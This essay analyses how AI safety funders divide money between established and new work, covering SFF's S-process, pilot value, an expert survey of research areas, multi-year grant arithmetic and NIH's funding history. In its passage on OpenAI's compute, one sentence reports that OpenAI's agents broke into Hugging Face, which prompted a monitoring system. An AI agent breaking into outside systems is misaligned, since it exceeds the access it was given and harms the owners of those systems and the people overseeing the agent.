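The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a method called the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"), which follows the equal-last-dollar rule more literally than most. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, drew curves showing how the value of funding each applicant would fall as its grant grew. They revised these curves after discussing them. Jaan Tallinn, who provided the money, drew similar curves for how much he wanted to rely on each evaluator, and he could adjust the final amounts.

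In the 2021 round, each evaluator rated each applicant with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. One entry on the list represented saving the money for a later round, so it worked as a funding bar. The software then took the evaluators in turn, giving $1,000 of each one's share to the applicant with the highest marginal value on that evaluator's curves, until the money ran out.

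Suppose an evaluator draws the value of each extra dollar as a straight line that falls to zero at $200,000, because the applicant can't use more. That value has halved by $100,000, so the applicant will probably get less than it needs. If the line reaches zero at $1 million instead, an extra dollar at $200,000 is still worth 80% as much as the first. Applicants therefore do better if they can describe a believable use for a large sum, which is easier for an established organisation than for two people with an idea.

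But the S-process also helps unusual proposals, because an applicant needs only one enthusiastic evaluator, not a majority. In 2025 SFF recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 97% of it came from the three evaluators on the "Freedom Track", which focuses on avoiding concentrations of authority. By contrast, about 74% of FAR.AI's $919,000 came from a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves, which suggests that many evaluators thought FAR.AI was fairly good and few put it first.

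Averaging across evaluators probably favours established work, which most of them already know, and SFF used it for only $3.6 million of the $34.3 million it recommended. The rest did not necessarily go to new problems, because one evaluator's enthusiasm can keep an old programme going as well as start a new one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, is older than almost every other group in the field.

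METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, got $548,000 in the same round. Only $120,000 was unconditional, and SFF had already awarded it as an early grant. The other $428,000 was a pledge to match outside donations. Applicants who accepted matching got a boost from the algorithm, which counted the good the outside money would do. Matching spreads the cost of a continuing programme over more donors, but the programme has to keep fundraising to get the whole sum.

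Marginal reasoning can leave a well-known programme short of money. If every donor assumes that someone else will cover its basic costs, each will see little value in giving to it, even if they all consider it important. thezvi urges donors not to think only on the margin.

The S-process has no fixed total. SFF estimated that it would give $10–20 million in 2025, but its recommendations came to well over $20 million. It estimated $2–4 million each for the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track, which concerns using AI to empower disadvantaged people. The Freedom Track's evaluators directed $14 million, and the Fairness Track's directed $1.8 million. Money moved towards the evaluators and applicants that Tallinn valued most, which is how the rule should work when the funder can also change the total.

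For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made a deliberate exception by creating separate rounds for three areas new to the fund: climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* sets out plans for $14–28 million in the main round and $6–12 million in the separate rounds. Each separate round has its own evaluators, who consider only applications on that theme, so nobody compares the marginal value of funding a climate project with that of funding an AI project.

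It can make sense to set aside a separate sum for new areas, because evaluators who know AI safety well may undervalue a field they don't know. But that sum doesn't grow with the rest of the budget. The planned theme rounds were 30% of the planned total. After the main round grew to $63 million, the same $6–12 million would be 9–16% of the total.

These calculations rely on rough guesses. thezvi put in far more than the required hours in 2024 and 2025 but still couldn't investigate every promising application seriously, and so relied partly on rules of thumb. The software can find the best division of the money for a given set of curves, but it can't correct a bad curve. Bad curves are usually a bigger problem for new work, because an evaluator with an hour to spare can check an established group's results but has to guess at a newcomer's.

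### What a pilot is worth

When a funder can't guess the value of new work, it may be able to pay for a small test. In another invented example, established work produces 2 units of good per $1 million. Work on a new problem has a 20% chance of producing 8 units per $1 million and an 80% chance of producing nothing, so its expected value is 1.6 units per $1 million. A funder that had to choose immediately should therefore put its whole $10 million budget into established work, which would produce 20 units of good.

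Now suppose a $0.5 million pilot reveals whether the new work succeeds. The funder then has $9.5 million left. If the pilot succeeds, the funder spends it all on new work and gets 76 units. If it fails, the money goes to established work and produces 19. The expected total is:

(0.2 × 76) + (0.8 × 19) = 30.4 units

That is half as much again as the funder would get without the pilot, even though the pilot finds nothing four times out of five. Most of the benefit comes from being able to act on a rare success. The funder would break even if the pilot cost $3.75 million, and at $0.5 million the pilot would be worthwhile even if its chance of success were only 2%.

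Those results are so favourable because the assumptions are generous. The pilot's result is always correct and arrives before the funder has to spend anything else. Neither kind of work has diminishing returns, so every dollar of the $9.5 million achieves as much in the new field as the first dollar spent there. The funder can stop and restart established work for free. It can also move all the remaining money, which funders with multi-year commitments can rarely do.

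Relaxing even one assumption substantially lowers the expected total. Suppose the pilot correctly identifies good work 80% of the time but also gives a positive result for 20% of useless work. After a positive result, the new work has only an even chance of being good. Backing it is still the right decision, but the expected total falls from 30.4 units to about 25.1. If the pilot is perfect but the new field can use only $4 million, with the rest going to established work, the total is 23.8. Both totals are still better than 20, so a cheap pilot can still be worthwhile under more realistic assumptions. A funder with ten candidate problems has a harder choice, because piloting all of them at this price would use half its budget.

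In February 2026 the Hewlett Foundation, a large US charity, announced $10 million in exploratory grants on emerging technology and security, with another $10 million planned for the rest of the year. In July it announced a five-year, $100 million initiative that built on those grants and covers AI, biotechnology and quantum computing (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). Five months is very little time to learn whether research works. The foundation may have learned something easier, such as which institutions had good people and plans, and that can be enough to justify a larger programme.

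### What experts would fund

A funder can also get estimates by surveying many specialists. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Expert Survey* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They listed 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated at least one area.

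Respondents gave each area two scores from 1 to 5. Importance was how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, which the survey defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability was how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to rank the areas, leaving out those with fewer than three ratings on either question. Some of the results were:

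| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Ratings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
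| Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| Measuring systems of several agents | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |

A small change in one person's score can reorder the top of the ranking. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations ranked second, but would have ranked fifth if one of the three people who rated their importance had scored it a point lower. The published top 15 also includes two areas with average tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.5, although the stated minimum was 4. Multiplying the scores treats a 4 as twice a 2, which a scale of agreement doesn't justify. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional.

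The broader patterns are more useful. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluation, detection or monitoring. Every area in the category on interacting agents, a much newer subject at the time, ranked in the top 30. So the experts' answers support both an established kind of work and a new problem.

O'Brien and colleagues asked what an extra $10 million would achieve, so their results don't show a funder with a shrinking budget what would be lost by taking $10 million away. If returns diminish, the last $10 million already in a programme does at least as much good as the next $10 million would. Cutting an area's funding can therefore be a mistake even if the area is a poor place for extra money.

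The survey also found areas that respondents considered very important but hard to advance with $10 million in two years. Many were in security, such as controlling access to models and protecting model supply chains. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a ranking by the security company Irregular, similarly finds that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out. It finds that shared foundations, such as assessment protocols and practices for responding to incidents, offer the best value for money. A small funder could reasonably leave the harder priorities to a government or a very large foundation, but if every funder reasons this way, nobody will pay for them.

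### Reasons to keep paying for established work

Continuing a programme keeps its results comparable over time. This is a good reason to continue a series that informs a decision, but it can also be used to justify never stopping. A smaller version of the test is often enough to keep the results comparable.

Trained staff are harder to replace. Five of the 31 survey respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities commented that the main obstacle was a lack of money for top talent. A funder that lets an experienced testing team break up may have to pay again to rebuild it.

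A funder that has invested in a team has a reason to keep the people, but not necessarily the test. People who know how to evaluate a model for cyber capabilities have most of the skills needed to evaluate it for manipulation. The funder can protect its investment by paying the team to work on the new problem, if the team is interested and somebody still runs the old tests that matter.

Known risks are also still growing. A programme that tests for cyber or biological capabilities faces stronger models each year, so its work may be more valuable than when it began. But growing risks also attract other money. If governments and AI companies quickly expand their own testing, the value of one foundation's contribution can fall even as the risk rises. The funder has to estimate the growth in both the risk and other funding, and the growth in other funding is easier to forget.

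Another, less flattering explanation for why evaluations attract money is that their output is easy to count. A grantee can report how many models it tested and how many benchmarks it published. A theorist who spends two years ruling out a bad approach has much less to report, and nobody can count the accidents that a security measure prevented.

The survey isn't evidence against this criticism, because its definition of tractability gives higher scores to work whose progress can be measured. Evaluating deception and hardening access controls both scored 4.75 for importance, but evaluating deception came third overall, while access control missed the top 15 because of its tractability score. Respondents may have thought that $10 million was too little for security engineering, or that its results would be too hard to measure. The question combined these two considerations, so we can't tell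 from the scores which mattered more.

Still, evaluations also scored well on importance, and that question didn't mention measurement. Countable results are also easier to check, which helps a funder notice when a programme is failing. The criticism therefore applies most to funders who count the wrong thing. The number of decisions that tests changed is a better measure than the number of tests. For example, Google made changes to Gemini after FAR.AI's test of manipulation.

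### Reasons to start on a new problem

The usual argument for funding new problems is that they are neglected. If returns are roughly logarithmic, the first $1 million spent on a problem does far more good than the hundredth million. But a problem may be neglected because others looked at it and found that it was unimportant, or that nobody knew how to make progress. The access-control scores show that an important subject can still look like a poor use of a modest grant. Neglect is a reason to investigate a problem, and a pilot is often the cheapest way to do that.

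OpenAI has made a related argument for funding a variety of approaches. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company on the need for research that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". If all the money goes to improving one approach and that approach fails, the improvements are worth little. Funding alternatives insures against this, but it means paying for work that, in most cases, will probably never be needed.

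Early work can also shape what follows. The philosopher Toby Ord discussed the timing of work against existential risks (those that threaten humanity's long-term future) in an essay published by the Global Priorities Project in 2014. He pointed out that a field's direction is easier to change before people have built careers and institutions around the wrong one. Training is worth more when people have longer to use it, and early recruits can recruit others. Some research has to be done in sequence, so extra money at the end can't make up for a late start.

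Ord weighed this against what he called nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what will help when a threat is far away, which means that work on specific solutions may turn out to address the wrong problem. He thought it plausible that specific research done at the time would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work to build up the field or improve its direction could be worth ten times as much. These figures were rough illustrations, but they imply that the first money for a distant problem should mostly go to finding out what the problem is and training people to work on it.

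Ord's advice relied on having time before the risk arrived. He cited a survey of experts whose median estimates gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, and concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. If a risk could arrive in two years, there is no time to wait for a clearer view and little time for new recruits to become useful. More recently, Ord has argued in *Broad Timelines* that the evidence is too weak to settle when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should affect how people divide the work among themselves.

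Cotton-Barratt worked out what such uncertainty means for spending. He compared work that would help if human-level AI came within 20 years with work that would help if it came in the 50 years after that. If it came early, fewer people would have had time to work on safety, so each contribution would matter more. His first model multiplies three ratios of soon to later: how likely each scenario is, how useful work done now would be in each, and how much more work the later scenario would eventually receive. Using the median estimates of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he got:

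0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Extra work on the early scenario was therefore about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, although the researchers thought the early scenario much less likely. His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% boost to a field today leaves it permanently 1% larger. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has had so far. The medians gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which made work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one.

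Only five people estimated most of these ratios, and they disagreed widely. Their figures for how much more work the later scenario would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30. Using 1.4 in the first model gives 0.46 instead of 3.3 and reverses the conclusion. The estimates also date from 2015, when far fewer people worked on AI safety. A funder can still use the method to find out which estimates its decision depends on.

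The models mainly support funding work on risks that could arrive before others have time to respond. These may be new problems or the cyber and biological risks that existing programmes already test for. A reader of Ord's essay objected that whoever starts early takes the easiest and most valuable projects and leaves harder ones for everyone who comes later, so the total achieved may not change. The objection holds if the others arrive before the risk does, but if the risk comes first, nobody else would have done those projects and the early money made a difference.

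Another advantage of new work is that funders learn from it. Even a failed project can help them choose the next one, whereas another year of a familiar programme may teach them little about where else money could go. The pilot example shows how valuable this can be, but only if the result could change the funder's plans. A funder who would continue the new programme after a bad result, or refuse to expand it after a good one, gains nothing from the test. It helps to write down before a pilot starts which results would lead to more money and which would end the programme.

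## How multi-year commitments reduce the money free for new work

A funder can act on a pilot's result only with money it hasn't already promised. If it makes four-year grants, it may have only a quarter of its budget free each year, and any budget cut comes out of that quarter first.

### What binds a funder

The most familiar commitment is the multi-year grant, such as Coefficient Giving's three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI. A grant agreement normally specifies when the funder must pay and on what grounds it may stop. A funder that stops for any other reason risks a legal dispute, and future recipients will trust it less. But every grant has an end date, so a funder that waits until then regains control of the money without breaking its promise.

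Permanent employment contracts have no end date. An institute that employs its own testers can cut posts, but it has to give notice and often pay compensation, which delays the savings. A hiring freeze is gentler but slower. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, the team takes about two years to shrink by a fifth, and the institute doesn't choose who leaves.

Computing contracts can be harder to leave than either, because the supplier may have built data centres to fulfil them. AI companies hold the largest such contracts, which cover their whole business, not just safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* reports that OpenAI had committed to roughly $600 billion of future data-centre spending, and that its finance chief worried about meeting the contracts if revenue grew too slowly. An evaluator that reserves a year of computing at a discount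 has the same problem on a small scale, because it must pay even when it has no models to test.

Public pledges are the easiest to abandon. Usually nobody can enforce them, so the main penalty for breaking one is embarrassment, and vague wording reduces even that. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the foundation pledged $25 billion with no time frame in October 2025, and in March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over the following year. Nobody can show that the foundation has broken the first pledge, however slowly it spends. Outsiders can check the second, though the answer may depend on whether they count approved grant agreements or the much smaller sum paid out.

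### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

An earlier pledge by OpenAI specified an amount and a time frame, but by most accounts it still didn't bind the company. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

OpenAI dissolved the team, which had about 25 people, in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to 20%. The team got its computing through the company's ordinary budget. Managers reassessed that budget every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024),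 the company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research.

Kahn's report gives no figure for what the team actually received, but the sources agreed on the main point. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

The pledge's wording was open to interpretation. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted computing that other researchers used. The 20% applied only to computing secured by July 2023, so if the company's total computing grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new total.

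The quarterly budget probably mattered more than the pledge's wording, because a team that has to win its share again every three months has only about three months of security, even under a four-year pledge. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to remove the chief executive and lost the struggle that followed. One said the shortage had existed from the start. A stronger pledge would have set an amount for each quarter and let an outsider publish what the team received.

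A company can also protect safety spending by tying it to the work that creates the risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, describes a monitoring system that OpenAI introduced for its riskiest work after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so safety spending grows with that work and no team has to ask for it. OpenAI could still reduce this spending by narrowing what the system covers.

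### The arithmetic of multi-year grants

A signed grant is a firmer commitment, and its effect on new work is easy to calculate. Suppose a funder has a steady budget of B a year and makes grants that last L years, which it pays in equal yearly instalments. Each year's group of new grants costs the same, so L groups share the budget equally, and L − 1 of them date from earlier years. The money free for new grants is:

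B − (L − 1)B/L = B/L

If the budget then falls by a fraction c, the older grants cost as much as before, so the free money is:

(1 − c)B − (L − 1)B/L = (B/L)(1 − cL)

New awards therefore fall by a fraction cL. They reach zero when c = 1/L, and if the cut is larger, the funder can't pay for all its existing grants.

In an invented example, a funder with £60 million a year makes four-year grants. Each year it has £15 million free for first instalments, and spending that money commits it to a total of £60 million over four years. Its budget then falls by 10% and stays at the lower level.

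| Year | Budget | Owed on earlier grants | Free for new grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | £60M | £45M | £15M |
| 1 | £54M | £45M | £9M |
| 2 | £54M | £39M | £15M |
| 3 | £54M | £39M | £15M |
| 4 | £54M | £39M | £15M |
| 5 | £54M | £45M | £9M |

A 10% budget cut reduces new awards by 40% in the first year, and the same dip returns in year 5. Once the budget is steady again, the funder can make new grants only with the money released by grants that end. In each of years 2, 3 and 4, ending grants release £15 million a year. In year 5, the smaller group of grants awarded in year 1 ends, releasing only £9 million a year. The dip then repeats every four years unless the funder acts to prevent it.

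The average over four years is £13.5 million, which is 10% less than before and matches the cut to the budget. The larger swings are only a matter of timing, but they matter to applicants, because a team that applies in year 5 competes for 40% less money than one that applied in year 4.

Longer grants don't increase the sum that a cut removes. They shrink the pot from which the funder has to take it.

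| Grant length | Free each year | Free in the first year of a 10% cut | Fall in new awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | £60M | £54M | 10% |
| 2 years | £30M | £24M | 20% |
| 4 years | £15M | £9M | 40% |
| 5 years | £12M | £6M | 50% |

Some of the free money goes to existing recipients, because those whose grants are ending usually ask for another. If the funder in the example normally renews two-thirds of these grants, renewals take £10 million of the £15 million, leaving £5 million for new recipients. In the first year of the cut, the same renewals would cost more than the £9 million that is free.

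*Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz, 2012) derives this arithmetic for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, and calls the result for four-year grants the Rule of Four. If a funder's grants vary in length, L is their average length.

A one-year budget increase can leave less money for new grants afterwards, just as a cut can. In one of Larson and colleagues' examples, an agency with $10 billion a year gets $12.5 billion for a single year and puts the extra money into four-year grants. Its new awards double to $5 billion that year and fall to zero the next.

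### What commitments do to the value of a pilot

The pilot in the previous section cost $0.5 million and had a one-in-five chance of success. For a funder that could move its whole $10 million, the pilot's expected gain was 10.4 units of good.

Now suppose the funder has already committed $8 million to established work. That money produces 16 units whatever the pilot finds. After paying for the pilot, the funder has $1.5 million left, which produces 12 units in the new field if the pilot succeeds and 3 units in established work if it fails:

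16 + (0.2 × 12) + (0.8 × 3) = 20.8 units

The gain is only 0.8 units. The pilot costs the same and is just as accurate, but the funder has much less money to act on a good result. The most it should pay for the pilot falls from $3.75 million to $0.75 million. If it has less than about $1.3 million uncommitted, it shouldn't run this pilot.

This calculation covers only one year's spending. If another $2 million becomes free the following year and the pilot's finding still holds, moving that money after a success would add 12 units, or 2.4 on average, bringing the pilot's total gain to 3.2 units. A funder with heavy commitments should therefore prefer pilots whose results will stay useful until its grants end, although this is difficult in a field where a test can stop being useful within months.

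### What happened in US medical research

Congress doubled NIH's budget from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, then let it level off. Because NIH's main research grants usually last four years, this period is a good test of how multi-year commitments reduce the money free for new work.

Larson and colleagues first modelled a simplified budget doubling, from $10 billion to $20 billion in equal steps. Money for new grants rose by 80% in the first year and fell by 31% in the first year the budget stayed flat. NIH's actual figures moved in the same directions but by much less. Money for new grants rose by 31% in 1999 and then more slowly, including by 10% in 2003. It grew by only 2% in 2004 and fell by 5% in 2005.

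NIH had limited the swings in the number of grants by making each grant larger during the boom and smaller afterwards. Even so, the number of new and renewed grants of its main type fell by 20% in three years. Younger researchers also did badly. Established scientists won much of the new money, and the average age of first-time recipients rose by two years.

Applicants' chances of winning a grant fell further than the number of awards did. In *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*, Berg (2026) shows that the success rate dropped from above 30% to 20% or less within a couple of years after the doubling ended. Berg, who ran one of NIH's institutes at the time, points out that applications surged just after the budget stopped growing. More people were competing because universities had built laboratories and taken on students in expectation of more grants.

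Inflation also reduced what NIH's budget could buy during the flat years. *Physician‐scientists in the United States at 2020* reports that the 2013 budget was $2.1 billion above its 2003 level in cash but 21.7% below it in real terms. Old commitments were therefore only one of at least three causes of the fall in success rates.

In 2025, NIH started paying for many more grants in full at the outset. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, from June NIH required half of that year's remaining awards to be multi-year grants paid in full upfront. The Scientist's *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* gives the example of a four-year grant of $250,000 a year, which now takes $1 million from the current year's budget instead of $250,000. NIH must also keep paying yearly instalments on its older grants, so it can afford fewer new grants until the older ones end.

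NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) gives these results for research project grants:

| Fiscal year | Applications | New and renewed awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 51,883 | 11,052 | 21.3% |
| 2024 | 55,418 | 10,265 | 18.5% |
| 2025 | 62,592 | 8,161 | 13.0% |

The number of new and renewed awards fell by a fifth in 2025, even though total spending on these grants rose by 3%. NIH attributes the drop partly to upfront payment. The success rate fell because there were fewer awards and more applications. If applications had stayed at their 2024 level, the rate would have been 14.7%, so fewer awards account for about 3.8 percentage points of the fall in the success rate and more applications for about 1.7.

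*Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report by the association of US medical schools (AAMC), estimates that the share of new and renewed research awards paid in full up front rose from 10% in 2024 to 25% in 2025. If every award lasted four years and cost the same, that change alone would reduce the number of awards by 26%. The number actually fell by 20.5%. A smaller fall makes sense because nearly half of the upfront awards were exploratory grants, which last at most two years.

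A larger shift would cut new grants more in the short run. R&D World's *What the NIH's new funding model means for your lab* reports Berg's estimate that paying 50% up front would reduce the number of grants from about 10,000 to 6,200, a fall of 38%. It also cites a blog's estimate of a 60% fall. The estimates may differ because one applies the 50% to the money for new grants and the other applies it to the number of grants. In the £60 million example, if half of the £15 million for new grants pays for whole grants and half pays for first instalments, it starts £37.5 million of work instead of £60 million, which is 38% less. If half of the new grants get full payment up front, the £15 million starts only £24 million of work, which is 60% less.

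The shortage of money for new work is temporary if the funder completes the switch to paying for grants up front. In the example, the funder starts £15 million of new work in the first year, then £30 million, £45 million and £60 million as the old instalments run out. From then on its whole budget is free each year, and a 10% budget cut reduces new awards by only 10%. R&D World describes this as the end of "out-year mortgages", which would leave NIH free to respond quickly to new crises. But new awards are reduced for the first three years, and researchers without other support may not be able to keep working that long.

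New awards had nearly recovered by fiscal 2026, when AAMC counted 15,680 competitive awards, 2% fewer than in 2024. An article in The Scientist had warned of two to three years with far fewer new awards. AAMC's count includes training and other grants as well as research projects, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate comparable with NIH's. Congress had limited upfront payments in 2026 to the previous year's amount.

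One reason for the recovery may be that grants NIH has already paid for in full need no further instalments, which leaves more money for new ones. By AAMC's count, all other awards, mostly continuing payments on existing grants, fell from about 48,000 in 2024 to about 41,000 in 2026.

Neither year shows the effect of multi-year commitments alone, because NIH funding was also delayed in both. WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026) reports that NIH committed its money about 44 days later than usual in fiscal 2025 and was 42 days behind in early July 2026, partly because officials had added another review. A government shutdown also delayed awards in autumn 2025.

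The administration proposed a 41% cut to NIH for 2026, which Congress rejected. With four-year grants, any cut above 25% leaves nothing for new awards. The Scientist's article also warned that a large cut would have forced NIH to almost stop making new awards or to reduce research already under way. The administration's budget request projected success rates of 10.3% for 2025 and 7.3% for 2026, according to Act for NIH's *FY2024 Success Rates for the Eight Largest NIH Institutes* (2025). The actual 2025 rate was 13.0%.

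Spending can also stay where it is long after the commitments behind it have ended. In *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021) compared NIH spending on 46 diseases in 2008 and 2019. A disease's funding in 2008 was the best predictor of its funding in 2019. After adjusting for earlier funding, they found no statistically significant association between spending and changes in the harm a disease caused. Four-year grants from 2008 had expired well before 2019, so binding commitments can't explain this. Renewals and reviewers who already know the field are more likely reasons.

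### How AI safety funders differ

NIH has to spend each year's budget within the year, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*. A foundation can save money in a good year and spend it in a bad one, so it can make as many new grants even when its income falls. Government testing institutes are more like NIH in this respect, although much of their committed money goes to salaries rather than grants.

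AI safety grants also vary more in length. Founders Pledge's manipulation task force lasts six months, while Nvidia's offer of computing power lasts five years. A funder with a steady budget has half of it free each year if its grants average two years, compared with a quarter if they average four. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. If so, long grants may even help it take on new work, because staff spend less time on renewals.

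Growth has the largest effect on how much money a funder has free for new work. A fast-growing funder has plenty because its commitments from earlier years are small compared with its current budget. If growth stops, the free money could shrink sharply as commitments take up a larger share of the budget.

Suppose a funder that makes four-year grants has doubled its budget every year and now has £60 million. It is paying £4 million, £8 million and £16 million on the last three years' grants, which leaves £32 million for new ones. The next year, its budget stays at £60 million. The oldest grants end, but the remaining ones cost £56 million, so only £4 million is free for new awards, 88% less than the year before.

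Private AI safety funders expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. If they put much of the increase into multi-year grants and the growth then stops, new applicants will be affected first, because much of the money will already be committed to existing grants. The NIH budget grew more slowly, doubling over five years, and applicants still struggled when it stopped growing.

### Designing grants that leave room for new work

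Recipients have good reasons to want long commitments. FAR.AI's plan to double its research staff, for example, would be hard to carry out on one-year grants. If a team has an 80% chance of renewal each year, someone who joins at the start has about an even chance of still being funded in the fourth year. Many people will turn down such a job, especially if they have to move country. Short grants make hiring as hard for new problems as for established programmes, because the first people to work on a new problem often have to leave a secure post.

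Paying up front gives recipients the most security. AAMC says up-front payment may bring them more stability and flexibility, and R&D World notes that a project that already has all its money can continue through a government shutdown. But the funder gives up control, because recovering money is harder than stopping payments.

A funder can offer some of this security and still keep money free, for example by staggering the end dates of its grants. In the £60 million example, suppose half of the money for new grants goes to three-year grants and half to five-year grants. The average is still four years, so the 10% cut still reduces new awards to £9 million in the first year. But the smaller group of grants made that year now ends in two stages, in years 4 and 6. This leaves £12 million free in each of those years, so the repeated dip is much smaller.

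Larson and colleagues tested a similar remedy on a simplified version of the doubling. Mixing three-, four- and five-year grants from the first year of growth reduced the later fall in new-grant money from 31% to 2%, but the initial jump was still 80%. Raising the budget slowly at first, then faster, reduced the jump to 42% and removed the fall. The software that found these solutions was given every future budget in advance, so a real funder should expect smaller benefits.

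A break point is a date partway through a grant when the funder may stop paying if the recipient hasn't met agreed conditions. If the four-year grants in the example had a break point after two years, £15 million of existing grants would come up for review each year, alongside the £15 million for new ones. The funder could then spread the £6 million cut evenly across both, so new awards would fall by 20% instead of 40%. But if the funder often stops halfway for reasons of its own, recipients will treat a four-year grant as a two-year one. The conditions should be in writing from the start, and a recipient that loses its funding may still need an exit grant.

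New teams need security most, so a funder could give them four years, which is long enough to hire people and produce results, and then renew their grants for two years at a time. If half of its new awards by yearly cost were four-year grants and half were two-year renewals, the average award would last three years and £20 million would be free each year instead of £15 million. Reviewing established teams twice as often would take more staff time, and it would free money for new problems only if the funder declined some renewals.

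The remaining remedy is a reserve. The 10% cut reduced new awards so sharply because it came all at once. If the budget had fallen by £1.5 million a year for four years, new awards would have dropped to £13.5 million and stayed there, with no recurring dip. After a sudden cut, a funder can get the same result by drawing £4.5 million from savings in the first year, £3 million in the second and £1.5 million in the third. The total is £9 million, or 15% of one year's original budget. An agency that can't carry money from one year to the next can't build such a reserve, so it has to persuade the legislature to phase in the cut.

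## Caps, minimums and bans on new starts

Money that a funder hasn't promised to anyone may still be hard to redirect. Legislatures and donors often set rules on what their money can buy, and managers have to follow those rules even when another use would do more good.

### How limits narrow a manager's choices

A cap is the most that a manager may spend on a purpose, and a minimum is the least. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft spending bill, sets both for a trade agency. The agency may spend no more than $294,300 of its $590 million on official representation abroad, and must spend at least $16.4 million on enforcing duties on underpriced or subsidised Chinese imports.

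A cap can leave money unused while good work goes unfunded. In an invented example, an agency has $20 million for AI work, and the law caps its testing team at $5 million. The testers could use $8 million this year, while the research teams could use only $12 million because they can't hire any faster. Without the cap, the agency would spend all $20 million. With it, testing gets $5 million, research gets $12 million and $3 million goes unspent.

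Adding a $20 million minimum for AI work as a whole wouldn't help the testers. The manager would have to spend the idle $3 million on research that can't use it well, perhaps by buying equipment early. Letting the manager move 15% of the $20 million budget between teams would solve the problem, since that equals the missing $3 million.

Limits fixed in dollars also become tighter or looser as the budget changes. In the earlier example of diminishing returns, a funder with $10 million did the most good by spending $7 million on established work and $3 million on a new problem. A minimum of $6 million for established work would make no difference to that funder. If the budget fell to $7 million, the best split would be $5 million and $2 million, but the minimum would force a split of $6 million and $1 million. A 30% cut to the budget would then reduce the new problem's funding by two-thirds,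 from $3 million to $1 million.

If the budget grew to $13 million, a $3 million cap on new work would keep it $1 million below the best amount of $4 million. The cap would make no difference after the cut.

A restricted grant can be spent on only one purpose, but it limits a manager less than it seems to if the recipient already spends its own money on that purpose. Suppose a charity spends $800,000 of unrestricted money on monitoring, and a donor gives it $500,000 for monitoring alone. The charity can spend the grant on monitoring and move $500,000 of its own money to something else. A restricted grant of $1 million would free only $800,000, and the charity would have to spend the other $200,000 on extra monitoring.

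Restrictions on how money is spent can hide a cut. This happened at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses the government's AI testing centre. Its main research account grew by $392 million (46%) in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, from $857.2 million to $1,249.2 million. But $405.3 million of the 2026 total was for projects that members of Congress had chosen, mostly outside NIST. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the money for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell by $13.3 million.

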